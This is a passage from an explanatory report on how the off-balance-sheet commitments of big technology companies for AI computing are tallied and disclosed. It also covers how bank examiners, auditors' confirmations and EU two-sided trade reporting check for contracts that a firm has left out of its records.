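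US banks follow more uniform reporting rules. Each quarter they complete a schedule, RC-L, for which technology companies file no equivalent. It has numbered entries for unused credit lines, standby letters of credit, derivatives and other off-balance-sheet items. All banks use the same definitions, so anyone can add one bank's figures to another's, and an examiner can check the entries against the bank's files. A bank must also separately describe any other off-balance-sheet liability larger than a quarter of its equity. The schedule is only as complete as the bank's own records, but it avoids the problem of Alphabet's two totals.

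### Changes in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. A company that did so could still publish first- and third-quarter figures in an earnings release, according to Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026). By July, FASB chair Richard Jones was planning for the likelihood of such an option, Cohn reported in *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting* (2026).

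The proposal would matter more for compute commitments than it might seem, because earnings releases often lack the footnotes, as Oracle's did in December 2025. Meta's commitments rose by about $105 billion between its June accounts and its October filing. On a six-monthly schedule, investors might not have learned of the increase until the annual report in early 2027.

None of the FASB projects in Mondaq's summary would change how a technology company reports purchase commitments, guarantees or leases that have not started. In the second quarter the board issued standards on preferred-stock dividends and environmental credits, and added several topics to its agenda, including what investment companies disclose about private credit. The private credit project might eventually reveal more about who lends to data centres.

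### Eight attempts to add it up

At least eight organisations have tried to add up the commitments disclosed in footnotes. Moody's counted only leases. The Wall Street Journal made a broader count in the summer of 2026, as did Morgan Stanley, whose analysis Axios reported in *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. The rating agency KBRA (2026) and the debt-news service 9fin also published totals. The Federal Reserve and the ECB followed in November. Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, then rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure from company filings.

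| Who counted | When | Companies | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February 2026, on accounts to the end of 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
| Wall Street Journal, quoted by MBI Deep Dives | Summer 2026 | Nine technology companies | Leases and purchase commitments, mostly for AI | About $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, reported by Axios | On accounts to mid-2026 | The five above, plus Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchases | About $3 trillion |
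| KBRA | August 2026 | The same seven | Contracts, plus guarantees at their maximum | $3.2 trillion |
| 9fin | On the latest results, 2026 | A group including SpaceX, Nvidia and the first five | Leases not yet commenced, unconditional purchase and supply commitments | $2.7 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, reported by Lichtenberg | 13 November 2026, on accounts to mid-2026 | The same seven as Morgan Stanley | Over $1 trillion of leases, over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
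| ECB, reported by Lichtenberg and Protos | 18 November 2026, on accounts to mid-2026 | The same seven, plus Anthropic | All off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion; $4.5 trillion in Protos |
| Cape Fear Advisors | 30 November 2026, on accounts to mid-2026 | The same seven as the Federal Reserve | $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchases, $115 billion of guarantees | $3.18 trillion |

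Press accounts differ on whether the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion includes ordinary debt. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, says it does, while Barr and Lichtenberg say it does not. Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction of the figure supports Barr and Lichtenberg, since it reached $3.18 trillion without counting any debt.

### Why the totals differ

Much of the spread between totals comes from their different dates. Moody's found that leases not yet commenced at its five companies rose from $231 billion to $662 billion during 2025. Morgan Stanley put the figure for the same five at $1.1 trillion by mid-2026. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew even faster, from $72.5 billion for 2025 to $707 billion. A total that was accurate in February could be more than a trillion dollars too low by August.

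Tallies made at about the same time differ because they cover different companies. The Journal's graphic, which concentrated on Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, showed $904 billion of future leases, while Morgan Stanley's tally was $1.1 trillion. Oracle's leases probably account for most of the difference.

Anthropic's presence in the ECB's sample is harder to assess. Anthropic would need about $1.3 trillion of its own commitments to explain the whole gap between $4.5 trillion and the rebuilt $3.18 trillion, and that amount would have to be checked against its prospectus. Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks also used different methods, so subtracting one company from the ECB's figure would not necessarily produce the Federal Reserve's.

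The contracts also vary in how binding they are. Meta calls its total non-cancelable, while Alphabet's larger total includes open purchase orders, so adding the two assumes that both companies are equally committed. Even firm commitments might shrink, because a supplier may prefer a smaller order to a bankrupt customer. Axios mentions possible renegotiation as a reason the $3 trillion may never be spent in full. The totals also include some spending that isn't for AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes content licences.

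#### Guarantees at their maximum

Barr described the Federal Reserve's figure as a "potential maximum nominal value", which counts each guarantee at its full cap, however unlikely payment is. If a company guarantees $100 billion and has a 5% chance of having to pay it all, the figure includes the full $100 billion, although the expected cost is $5 billion.

Counting guarantees at their maximum has little effect on the total, because they make up about 4% of the rebuilt figure. In August, after the accounts used in the rebuild had closed, Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion. Adding it would raise the share to about 7%. Most of the $3 trillion is rent and orders that the seven companies have themselves promised to pay for.

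The average cost can also understate the risk. These guarantees pay out when a tenant or developer fails, and a fall in demand for AI could make many of them fail together. The caps are useful for estimating how much the guarantors could lose in a bad year, but not for estimating what the guarantees are likely to cost.

#### Future rent beside present debt

Accountants record a lease that has started at its present value, the sum that would cover the payments today if it earned interest until each fell due. For equal annual payments,

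present value = annual payment × [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. At 6%, a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year enters the balance sheet at $9.7 billion on the day it starts. The day before, the footnote showed $15 billion. Adding the footnotes to the balance sheet, or drawing one as the hidden part of an iceberg as the Journal did, mixes the two measures.

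MBI Deep Dives quotes the accounting analyst Olga Usvyatsky, who estimated the effect of discounting from leases that had already started. Their present value was about 20% below the remaining payments, and the same discount would cut the Journal's $904 billion to about $723 billion. MBI Deep Dives replied that the discount should be larger, because many existing leases have little time left while many new ones will run for 15 or 20 years. The formula supports this, since it gives a 35% discount for the 15-year lease above. A discount of that size would cut the $904 billion to about $585 billion.

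For a four-year lease, though, the discount is only 13%. Totals for short leases also leave out the most, since these leases tend to come with renewal options and guarantees. So discounting corrects an overstatement in the tallies but not the understatement from these omissions, and nobody outside the companies has the terms to work out which is larger.

#### The same money counted twice

Suppose a developer promises a cloud company $100 billion for computing. To supply it, the cloud company orders $60 billion of chips from a designer, and the designer orders $30 billion of manufacturing. If all three buyers are in the sample, the tally comes to $190 billion, although the developer's $100 billion is meant to pay for the whole chain.

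Whether this is double counting depends on what the total is used for. The total overstates how much money customers must eventually find. But each company does owe its own supplier, and if the developer fails, the cloud company still owes $60 billion and the designer $30 billion. The larger sum is therefore more useful to a central bank worried about losses spreading.

All the samples that include Nvidia or Broadcom alongside the cloud companies have some of this overlap. The ECB's sample probably has more, because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Alphabet and gets chips from Broadcom, and all four companies are in it. A single building can also be counted twice, since Meta owes rent on the Louisiana campus and has guaranteed its value. Meta could have to pay both, so adding them is defensible when estimating a maximum.

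The "maximum" totals are still not true upper bounds, because they exclude renewals that the tenant is not reasonably certain to take up and everything signed after June. OpenAI, whose rent helps support some of the largest projects, is in neither central bank's sample.

### Whether a footnote hides anything

Usvyatsky objects to calling these commitments hidden. In an analysis that the National Law Review published in abridged form, she points out that the Journal could assemble its estimate only because the companies had reported the figures to the SEC. She also rejects the comparison with Enron, which used off-balance-sheet entities to hide debts and losses from investors. MBI Deep Dives agrees with her and adds that the commitments look manageable when spread over the years they fall due.

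The rebuilt total is good evidence for her side. A small firm came within about 4% of the level it read off the Federal Reserve's chart, using only documents that anyone can download. The amounts were therefore publicly available, even if the disclosure has other faults.

Those who call the commitments hidden or opaque are mostly concerned with something other than the amounts. The ECB objects that the promises are economically like debt but do not appear as liabilities. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the opacity of AI financing partly to interlinked ownership. Barr worried about who would bear the losses. A cloud company's lease supports a developer's loan, and a bond fund or life insurer may hold the riskiest part of that loan. None of them can see the whole chain in the cloud company's footnotes, and Barr thought this could make a sell-off worse.

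Information can also be public long before anyone uses it. KBRA calculates that its seven companies' commitments already stood at $575 billion at the end of 2024. Yet, as Lichtenberg notes, the Federal Reserve's stability report first included a section on borrowing for data centres in November 2026, after five editions without one. The Fed's staff may well have been following the subject earlier. Bond investors seem to have noticed something, because the ECB found that the extra yield on hyperscalers' bonds had risen, though heavy ordinary borrowing would have had the same effect.

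The dispute is therefore less about the totals than about the terms behind them, and Usvyatsky herself thinks that disclosure of commitments and guarantees could improve. Restoring the SEC's table would show when payments are due and make all companies use the same definition. It would not show whether a commitment can be cancelled or the expected payout on a guarantee.

The eight tallies would not uncover a missing contract either, because they all draw on company filings. If one of the companies had left out a $50 billion contract, every tally covering that company would have been $50 billion too low, and the tallies would have agreed with one another just as well. The only assurance that published accounts offer against such an omission is the auditor's opinion on the financial statements, which depends on what the auditor found in the company's own records.

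## Examination of a firm's own records

Bank examiners also search a firm's own records, and they have wider powers than auditors. Their approach to off-exchange contracts dates from the late 1970s, when some US banks were taking fees for such a large volume of standby contracts that they could hardly afford to honour them.

### The 1980 rules for banks

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees nationally chartered banks. On 15 November 1979 they announced a joint policy on forward, standby and futures contracts and asked for comments (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint policy statement on forward placement or delayed delivery contracts*, 1979). They issued another version on 12 March 1980.

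The agencies had found banks whose standby contracts were very large relative to the bank's size. Suppose a bank with $5 million of capital issues $50 million of standby contracts for a 1% fee. It collects $500,000 at once, but a 10-point fall in the price of the securities would cost it $5 million, all of its capital. The agencies concluded that banks were issuing the longest contracts mainly to earn fees or bet on interest rates, rather than to acquire the securities. They therefore announced that they would ordinarily treat issuing a standby contract of 150 days or more as an inappropriate practice.

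For other contracts, they required a bank's board to approve a written policy and set limits on positions. At least once a month, the board, one of its committees or the internal auditors had to compare the bank's positions with those limits.

The bank also had to keep a commitment register, a list of all its promises to deliver or accept securities. The register had to show at least the type, amount and maturity date of each contract, its cost and current market price, and any cash held as margin. These contracts were not on the balance sheet at the time, so without a register an examiner might have had to work out the total from letters in the traders' files.

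Banks had to revalue their open contracts at least monthly, whether or not they had posted margin, and generally had to charge losses to current earnings. They could no longer count a standby fee as income on the day they received it. Instead, the fee became income when the contract expired unused, or reduced the recorded cost of the securities if the other side sold them to the bank. This removed much of the appeal of writing standby contracts to improve the current quarter's profit.

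A bank had to describe its contracts in a note to its accounts if they materially affected its financial condition, and to monitor how much it could lose if each customer or dealer defaulted. It also had to have different people agree trades and record them, because a trader who did both could leave a contract off the register.

### Credit unions and disguised losses

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises federal credit unions, went further in 1979. Its *Interpretative Ruling* explained a new rule that banned standby contracts and allowed forward contracts only under certain conditions.

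| | Banks, 1980 | Federal credit unions, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Standby contracts | Ordinarily inappropriate at 150 days or more | Banned |
| Register | Type, amount, maturity, cost, market price, margin cash | Full description, trade and settlement dates, amount, interest rate, price, seller's name |
| Valuation | At least monthly, with losses generally charged to earnings | Market price in a monthly footnote, with any loss recorded at settlement |
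| Disclosure | A note, if the activity is material | A footnote every month until the purchase |

The seller's name is a useful addition because it tells an examiner whom to ask about the contract. Before agreeing to buy anything, credit unions also had to write a cash-flow projection showing that they could pay. Some objected to the footnotes because they did not want to show members large gaps between book and market values. The NCUA replied that members and creditors needed this information to decide where to put their money.

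The NCUA had documented a growing number of credit unions that hid or postponed losses, usually because officials wanted to pay dividends that the losses would have prevented. The most common method was adjusted trading. Suppose a credit union has agreed to pay $1 million for a security that is worth only $900,000 on the settlement date. Its broker agrees to buy the security back for $1 million, and in return the credit union commits to pay $1 million later for a different security, also worth $900,000. The credit union reports no loss, but it has now committed to overpay by $100,000 for the second security.

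Some brokers would not overpay for the first security without protection, so they asked for the $100,000 as an up-front fee and returned it when the credit union bought the second security. The credit union usually recorded the fee as money owed to it or as some other asset, and an examiner who asked what that asset was could have uncovered the loss. The monthly footnote would also have shown, almost as soon as the credit union signed the new contract, that the contract was $100,000 above the market price.

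### How a modern examination works

The OCC's *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives* (1997), a booklet in the Comptroller's Handbook, is the most detailed public account of an examination of off-exchange contracts. The OCC rewrote the examination procedures in February 1998.

Examiners begin by reviewing past reports and working papers, then send the bank a request letter. The OCC's model letter for dealers, which are banks that sell derivatives to customers, has 50 items. They include board and committee minutes since the last examination, pay plans for traders, reports of unusually large deals, brokerage fees, pending lawsuits, and a list of customer deals that the bank ended or changed in the past year. The letter for banks that only use derivatives themselves has 31 items and leaves out the brokerage reports, although a broker's bill can reveal a trade that the bank never recorded.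 Examiners are supposed to tailor the letter, so they could add a request for these reports.

Supervisors then interview managers and traders about strategy and choose periods to study closely, particularly those with unusual profits or volatile prices. They also follow one real trade ticket through the bank, from the trader's spoken agreement to the final entry in the books. This shows how long a deal can exist before it appears in the accounts, and who could prevent it from being recorded.

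The January 1997 edition also contained an internal control questionnaire with 59 questions, many of them about separation of duties. Examiners had to find out, for example, whether confirmation letters from counterparties went to the back office, which processes trades, or to the traders. They also asked whether the back office compared each letter with the earlier spoken agreement, and whether anyone made unannounced counts of collateral.

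A bank can answer all these questions correctly and still ignore its own rules, so the same edition had 23 verification procedures, most of which compared two sets of records.

| What the examiner took | What the examiner compared it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trade tickets from several traders and days | That day's ledgers, profit reports and position reports | Someone recorded the deal in one place but not another |
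| Tickets left over at the end of a day | The next day's entries | The bank entered the deal late or not at all |
| Large trades | The named counterparty's business and ability to pay | The named party was acting for someone else |
| Collateral agreements | Safekeeping records and replies from counterparties | The collateral was missing or the terms differed |
| All confirmation letters arriving over several days | The bank's recorded contracts | Someone made a contract but did not record it |

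For the last test, examiners and the bank's auditors intercepted the letters in the mail room before anyone else at the bank could remove one. This was the most direct search for missing contracts among the 23 procedures, because the letters came from outsiders who did not know that anyone was checking. But it could find only contracts whose letters arrived that week, and a data-centre lease may produce no routine letters.

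Examiners finish by rating the amount of risk as low, moderate or high, and the bank's management of it as strong, satisfactory or weak. They report serious problems to the board, along with the cause, the likely result of doing nothing, and who has promised to fix each problem by when.

### What is still in force

The 1980 policy partly survives in a version for companies that own banks. In *Financial Contracts*, which is still part of its regulations, the Federal Reserve expects these companies to set limits, review their positions at least monthly and keep an internal audit programme. It also expects them to use their own contracts to reduce risk, not to speculate.

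The status of the version for banks is less clear. The OCC's list of circulars in force includes one on derivatives from 1993 but none on forward contracts from 1979 or 1980, and *Rescinded Banking Circulars* doesn't list one either. *Rescinded Trust Banking Circulars* shows that the OCC withdrew a 1981 circular on forward contracts in trust departments as out of date. The accounting parts of the version for banks matter little now, since banks must carry derivatives at their current value.

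The OCC (2025) withdrew another 55 old documents in December 2025, but in mid-2026 it still listed the derivatives booklet with its 1998 procedures. That edition has no separate questionnaire or verification section, so the mail-room test comes from the older text. Examiners still have the legal power to run that test.

Other agencies moved from detailed rules towards general guidance. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the former regulator of savings associations, proposed dropping its extensive requirements for how boards authorise futures and options. General guidance can cover contracts that nobody foresaw in 1980. But an examiner needs much more judgement to decide whether a bank's records are adequate for its business than to make a quick check that a register has a maturity date for every contract.

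### Testing in two directions

An examiner can pick an entry from the firm's contract register, ask for the signed contract, and compare the amounts and dates. Auditors call this vouching. It can expose an invented contract or a wrong price, but not a contract the firm left out of the register.

To find contracts missing from the register, an examiner has to start with other records and check whether the contracts they point to are in the register. Auditors call this tracing. Negotiating and carrying out a contract usually creates records in several parts of a company, and the people who create them may not know that anyone wants the contract hidden.

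| Starting point | Contract it could reveal | Why there may be no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fee received | Standby contract or guarantee | Forward contracts usually carry no fee, and the parties can build a fee into the price |
| Deposit or collateral paid out | Derivative, lease or chip order | Suppliers may not ask a strong company for a deposit |
| Lawyer's bill | Any contract that took long to negotiate | The company used its own lawyers, or the bill is vague |
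| Board minutes | Contract large enough to need approval | Managers split it into smaller contracts |
| Broker's statement | Derivative arranged by a broker | The parties dealt with each other directly |

Fees are good evidence partly because regulators treat them as a sign of a binding promise. Under the Federal Reserve's *Branch and Agency Examination Manual* (2026), which covers foreign banks' US offices, a promise to lend counts as a commitment if the office has charged a fee for it. For a company buying computing capacity, the payments it makes are likely to be better evidence than the fees it receives, since it may have to pay a deposit or part of the price in advance.

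These tests depend heavily on the separation of duties. A treasurer who signs contracts, opens the mail and keeps the cash records can hide a contract by leaving out a few entries. If three departments split this work, the treasurer has to get their help or deceive them all. An examiner who finds weak separation therefore has reason to trust the bank's other records less.

### An unexplained fee

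Suppose a bank's register lists 14 contracts and an examiner has traced each to a signed letter. The examiner then tries to account for the bank's fee income.

1. The bank received $610,000 in fees during the year. Its loans, letters of credit and registered contracts explain $535,000. A single receipt of $75,000 on 3 March is left over.
2. The bookkeeper recorded it as miscellaneous income. The payment record shows that it came from a mortgage company that has not borrowed from the bank.
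3. The bank normally charges between 0.75% and 1% for a standby contract. If this payment is a standby fee, the contract is for between $7.5 million and $10 million.
4. The examiner looks through other records from around that date and finds a lawyer's bill for reviewing a "purchase commitment".
5. Asked about the bill, the treasurer produces a letter. The bank has promised to buy $10 million of mortgage-backed securities at face value if the mortgage company chooses to sell them on 30 September.

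The securities now trade at 94, so the bank would lose $600,000 on the purchase, or $525,000 after the fee. Under the 1980 rules, the bank should have recorded the contract in its register, revalued it every month and waited before counting the fee as income. The contract runs for 211 days, past the 150-day mark.

The same treasurer may have signed other contracts, so the examiner must also search earlier years for payments from this mortgage company and for other miscellaneous income that looks like a percentage of a round number. If the treasurer had claimed that the $75,000 was a consulting fee, the examiner could have written to the mortgage company to check.

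Most unexplained receipts have more ordinary explanations, such as a refund or a payment recorded under the wrong heading. The method would also have missed a forward contract for the same securities, because the firm would have received no fee.

### Why examiners miss contracts

Examiners rarely have time to check everything, so they take samples. If a bank has N receipts, k of which come from hidden contracts, and an examiner checks n of them at random, then

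chance of picking at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n / N)^k

For a bank with 2,000 receipts, this gives:

| Receipts from hidden contracts | Examiner checks 100 | Examiner checks 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |

A random sample is therefore a poor way to find one large hidden contract. The examiner will usually do better to use a computer to match as many receipts as possible to known business, then study the rest. But if 400 receipts remain and each takes two hours to explain, one examiner would need 20 weeks. Checking only receipts above $50,000 might take a few days, but a treasurer who knew the threshold could ask for the $75,000 in two payments.

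Examiners generally visit US banks every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and well run. Off-exchange contracts are only one of many subjects they cover, along with loans and deposits. Better records can raise the chance of finding a hidden contract without more frequent visits, because examiners then have fewer unexplained items to follow up.

Testing in either direction still relies on records that the bank made or kept. A side agreement in a manager's private email may leave no trace in the ledger, the minutes or the lawyers' bills. The older OCC procedures included listening to recordings of traders' calls, which could catch spoken promises, but only those made on a recorded line.

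A bank can also book a contract at another company. The Federal Reserve expects contracts that hedge a bank's interest-rate risk to be on the bank's own books, not its parent's, and the bank's managers to be responsible for them. It also supervises the parent, so its staff can examine both sets of records. This does not help if the contract belongs to an outside company that no bank supervisor examines. The bank's files may then show only a guarantee, or nothing if the promise of support was informal.

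Examiners might not keep a full copy of a document they review. In July 2026 the three federal banking agencies set out a common approach to highly sensitive material in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). Bank managers propose which documents should get special handling, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). Examiners may then read these documents at the bank without copying them to agency systems, as described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). If they need to keep something, a redacted or summary version may be enough, according to Lofchie's *Bank Regulators Set Coordinated Approach to Handling Sensitive Information Requested During Examinations*.

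Orrick's examples are mostly about computer security, such as network diagrams and the results of simulated attacks, so the policy may have little effect on contract files. If a bank did use the policy for contracts, examiners the following year would have less to compare with what the bank showed them.

### What examinations find

US examination reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often examiners discover a missing contract. Even the agencies could count only the missing contracts their examiners found, not the ones they overlooked. The available research is mostly about the ratings that examiners give banks.

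*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, the study could compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Examiners with access to the same bank can evidently reach quite different conclusions, although a tougher rating does not show that an examiner is better at finding hidden contracts.

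### Examiners who stay at the bank

At the largest US banks, supervisors keep teams in place throughout the year, so a manager cannot hide a contract simply by waiting for a visit to end. Resident examiners can ask about a deal soon after traders agree to it, while people still remember the reasons for it. They also learn what the bank's normal reports look like, so they are more likely to notice a new type of contract or an unusual fee.

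JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 showed how limited the advantage of having examiners on site can be. The bank lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives managed from its London office while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to notice when other reports stopped arriving.

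The bank had recorded the trades, and the OCC had the power to demand those records, but its examiners relied on the reports the bank chose to send them. A resident team that spent some time tracing payments, collateral and incoming letters back to the bank's lists would have depended less on those reports, but it would still have seen only one side of each contract.

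## Counterparties' records: confirmations and two-sided reporting

A verifier can check one party's account of a contract against the other's. An auditor can ask the other party to confirm the contract, or the law can require both parties to report it to a trade repository, which compares the reports.

### How an auditor asks

The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules on confirmations in audits of US public companies for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms.) The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send each request directly to the counterparty, and receive the reply directly. If the client handled the correspondence, it could skip a counterparty that might contradict it, change an address or rewrite a reply.

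A reply that goes to the client first doesn't count as a confirmation, and the auditor has to ask the counterparty to resend it directly. A spoken reply doesn't count either. The auditor should be suspicious if a reply comes from an address other than the one on the request, has no signature, or doesn't include the original message. Many auditors send and receive confirmations through an electronic service, but they must first check that the client cannot override the service's controls. The PCAOB reported in the Federal Register (2023) that its inspectors had kept finding problems with confirmations and that it had punished auditors who lost control of the process.

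Suppose a cloud company's records show that a customer owes it $40 million. The auditor can word the request in three ways:

- A positive request states the $40 million and asks the customer to reply whether or not it agrees.
- A negative request states the $40 million and asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees.
- A blank request leaves out the figure and asks the customer to fill it in.

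A blank request can produce better evidence because the customer has to look up the answer, but fewer customers reply. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own, because a customer who doesn't reply may not have read the request.

Auditors can also ask about a contract's terms. If a complex or unusual deal carries a significant risk of misstatement, the auditor should consider confirming the risky terms, including any side agreement the auditor has reason to suspect. For the chip supplier with a firm $500 million order and a secret letter allowing returns, the auditor would ask the customer whether any other document or spoken promise changes the order. The customer's general counsel is a better person to ask than the purchasing manager who signed the secret letter. *An Analysis of Confidence Levels and Retrieval of Procedures* (Rogers, 1993) describes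 cases in which auditors wrote to people at the wrong level of an organisation, and the customers later denied owing the money.

A confirmation can also reveal a contract that the client left off its list. An auditor who writes to a bank about a client's cash should consider also asking about credit lines, other debts and guarantees, because the bank may mention one that the client did not. This works only with counterparties the auditor already knows about.

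The PCAOB requires outside evidence of this kind only for cash and for money that customers or borrowers already owe. For long-term purchase contracts and leases that have not started, the auditor decides whether to seek it. An AI developer's auditor could therefore finish its work without writing to any of the developer's chip suppliers. The cloud company's auditor would check the developer's unpaid bills, but would not have to confirm the much larger amount of computing still to be delivered.

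### A forged reply

Russell Wasendorf, the founder of the US futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, forged bank statements for nearly 20 years to hide that he was spending his customers' money. When outsiders wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, their letters went to a post-office box that Wasendorf had rented and presented as the bank's address. He filled in the false balance, forged a signature and posted the reply.

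In 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry body that supervised Peregrine, began to obtain balances electronically from the banks. This exposed the fraud within days, and about $215 million of customers' money was missing. Until then the association had written to a third party for confirmation, as examiners normally do, but had used an address supplied by the person it was checking. An auditor can avoid this mistake by finding the address independently.

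### Confirming a wrong balance

Honest counterparties also make mistakes. Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, tested this by sending confirmation letters to customers of a clothing shop in Stillwater, Oklahoma. A local accounting firm allowed its name to be used so that the letters looked like part of an audit. Some letters stated the correct balance, and others stated a balance that was 5% or 20% too high or too low.

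Of 136 customers who received a positive request with a wrong balance, 63 reported the error, 42 (40% of those who replied) confirmed the wrong balance, and 31 did not reply. Of another 136 who received a negative request with a wrong balance, only 26 reported the error. An auditor who took silence as agreement would have accepted the wrong balance for most of the others.

When the balance was 20% too high, 20 of 34 customers caught the error, compared with 13 of 34 when it was 5% too high. Blank requests did not solve the problem, since only 38 of the 70 customers who received one gave the right balance. Eight gave a wrong one, and nearly all the others did not reply.

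Yeary's figures also cast doubt on the usual practice of sending a second request to customers who don't reply. Among customers who answered the first positive request, which stated a wrong balance, 50 caught the error and 20 confirmed the balance. Among those who answered only the second request, 13 caught the error and 22 confirmed the balance. Those 22 may have signed the form because it was the quickest way to stop the letters.

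Yeary also reviewed four earlier experiments, by Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967), Sauls (1969), Hubbard and Bullington (1972), and Warren (1973).

| Experiment | Whose accounts | Planted error | Caught with positive requests | Caught with negative requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Bank customers | Wrong code number on the statement | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls | Bank borrowers | Balance about 10% too high | 43% | Not tested |
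| Hubbard and Bullington | Customers of a fuel distributor | Balance too high | 51% | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Customers of a fuel distributor | Balance too low | 46% | 35% |
| Warren | Credit union members | Balance wrong by 5% or 10% | 29% | 17% |
| Yeary | Customers of a clothing shop | Balance wrong by 5% or 20% | 46% | 19% |

Some of the samples were very small, and Sauls's 43% is 13 people out of 30. But Rogers describes a later experiment, by Caster in 1990, in which recipients caught a similar share of the planted errors, 47%.

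These rates probably understate how well confirmation works for large contracts. The average customer in Yeary's shop owed $73 and may not have kept the receipt, while a cloud company with a $5 billion contract has lawyers who can check the terms. A supplier also has a reason to object if a customer reports owing it too little. Warren found that people were better at catching errors that would have cost them money, although Yeary found no clear difference.

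The rates also overstate how well the method works, because every experiment changed a figure for an account already on the list. None removed an account to see whether anyone would mention it, and none involved a customer who had agreed to help with the deception.

### Making both sides report

A confirmation covers one contract on one date, and only if an auditor requests it. Trade repositories are meant to keep a permanent record. The G20 agreed on them at its Pittsburgh summit in September 2009 but left each jurisdiction to write its own rules.

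In the European Union, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires both parties to report by the end of the next business day after they sign, change or end a contract. In 2025 about 184,000 parties reported, with an average of 35.6 million positions open at a time, according to slides from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the EU's repositories.

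The United States mostly relies on one report per swap. If a dealer trades with a customer, only the dealer reports. This is cheaper because dealers are party to nearly all swaps and already have the necessary computer systems, and nobody has to work out whether two reports describe the same contract. The European design costs more, but it gives supervisors something to compare each report with.

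Comparing millions of reports requires standard codes, because one bank might write "Siemens" where another writes "Siemens AG, Munich". International bodies developed three:

- The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a firm. A supervisor can use it to add up one firm's contracts with all its counterparties.
- The unique transaction identifier is a code of up to 52 characters for a single contract. One party creates it and passes it to the other, and both put it in their reports.
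- The unique product identifier is a 12-character code for a type of derivative, which lets a supervisor group similar contracts.

### One swap, two reports

Suppose a bank in Paris and an insurer in Munich agree on a Monday to swap interest payments on €50 million for five years.

1. The bank creates a transaction identifier and sends it to the insurer.
2. On Tuesday each side reports the swap to a repository. They may use different repositories, which then exchange data.
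3. The repositories look for two reports with the same transaction identifier and the same two firms. They find both, so the reports pair.
4. The repositories then compare the contents.

| Field | Bank's report | Insurer's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | Same code | Same code | Paired |
| The two firms | Bank, insurer | Insurer, bank | Paired |
| Fixed interest rate | 2.5% | 2.5% | Match |
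| End date | Five years from signing | Five years from signing | Match |
| Notional amount | €50,000,000 | €5,000,000 | No match |

5. The repositories tell both sides about the mismatch. The insurer checks the signed confirmation, finds that a clerk left out a zero, and corrects its report.

If only the insurer had reported, the supervisor would have recorded a swap a tenth of its true size, with no reason to question it. But two-sided reporting can also cause double counting. If the clerk had mistyped the transaction identifier as well, the repositories could not have paired the two reports, and a supervisor who added them up would have counted two swaps totalling €55 million.

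### How often the reports agree

At first, repositories properly matched only 40% of reported swaps, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. ESMA disclosed the figure after a freedom of information request from the trade publication Risk.net. Many in the industry had expected it to be even lower.

ESMA pressed firms to use the same transaction identifiers, and in April 2024 new rules introduced a single file format and the product identifier. ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) shows that repositories rejected about 20% of reports when the rules took effect, but only 1% to 2.5% by February 2025. Pairing improved over the same period, as Finberg (2025) reported for the data company S&P Global, and continued to improve in 2025, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

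| Period | Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years of EMIR | 40% | Swaps that repositories had properly matched | FX Markets |
| Before April 2024 | Below 60%, estimated | Reports of single trades that had a partner | Finberg |
| May 2024 | About 64% | The same | Finberg |
| End of 2024 | Nearly 80% | The same | Finberg |
| End of 2025 | About 88% to 90% | Reports that had a partner, worked out from the 10% to 12% that did not | ESMA |

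The table's early and later figures measure different things, so they don't show that agreement rose from 40% to 90%. The early figure was for matching, so a swap with two conflicting reports may have counted as a failure. The later ones are for pairing, so the €50 million swap above would count as a success even before the insurer corrected its report. All the figures count reports, so a 90% rate could leave out a large or a small part of the market by value.

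A related measure compares the number of new trades that two firms each report making with each other. ESMA flagged about half of the records on this measure in mid-2024 and just under 20% in late 2025. Valuations, which a supervisor needs to estimate what a contract could cost, were missing from more than 25% of open derivatives in the second quarter of 2025 and from around 10% by the end of the year.

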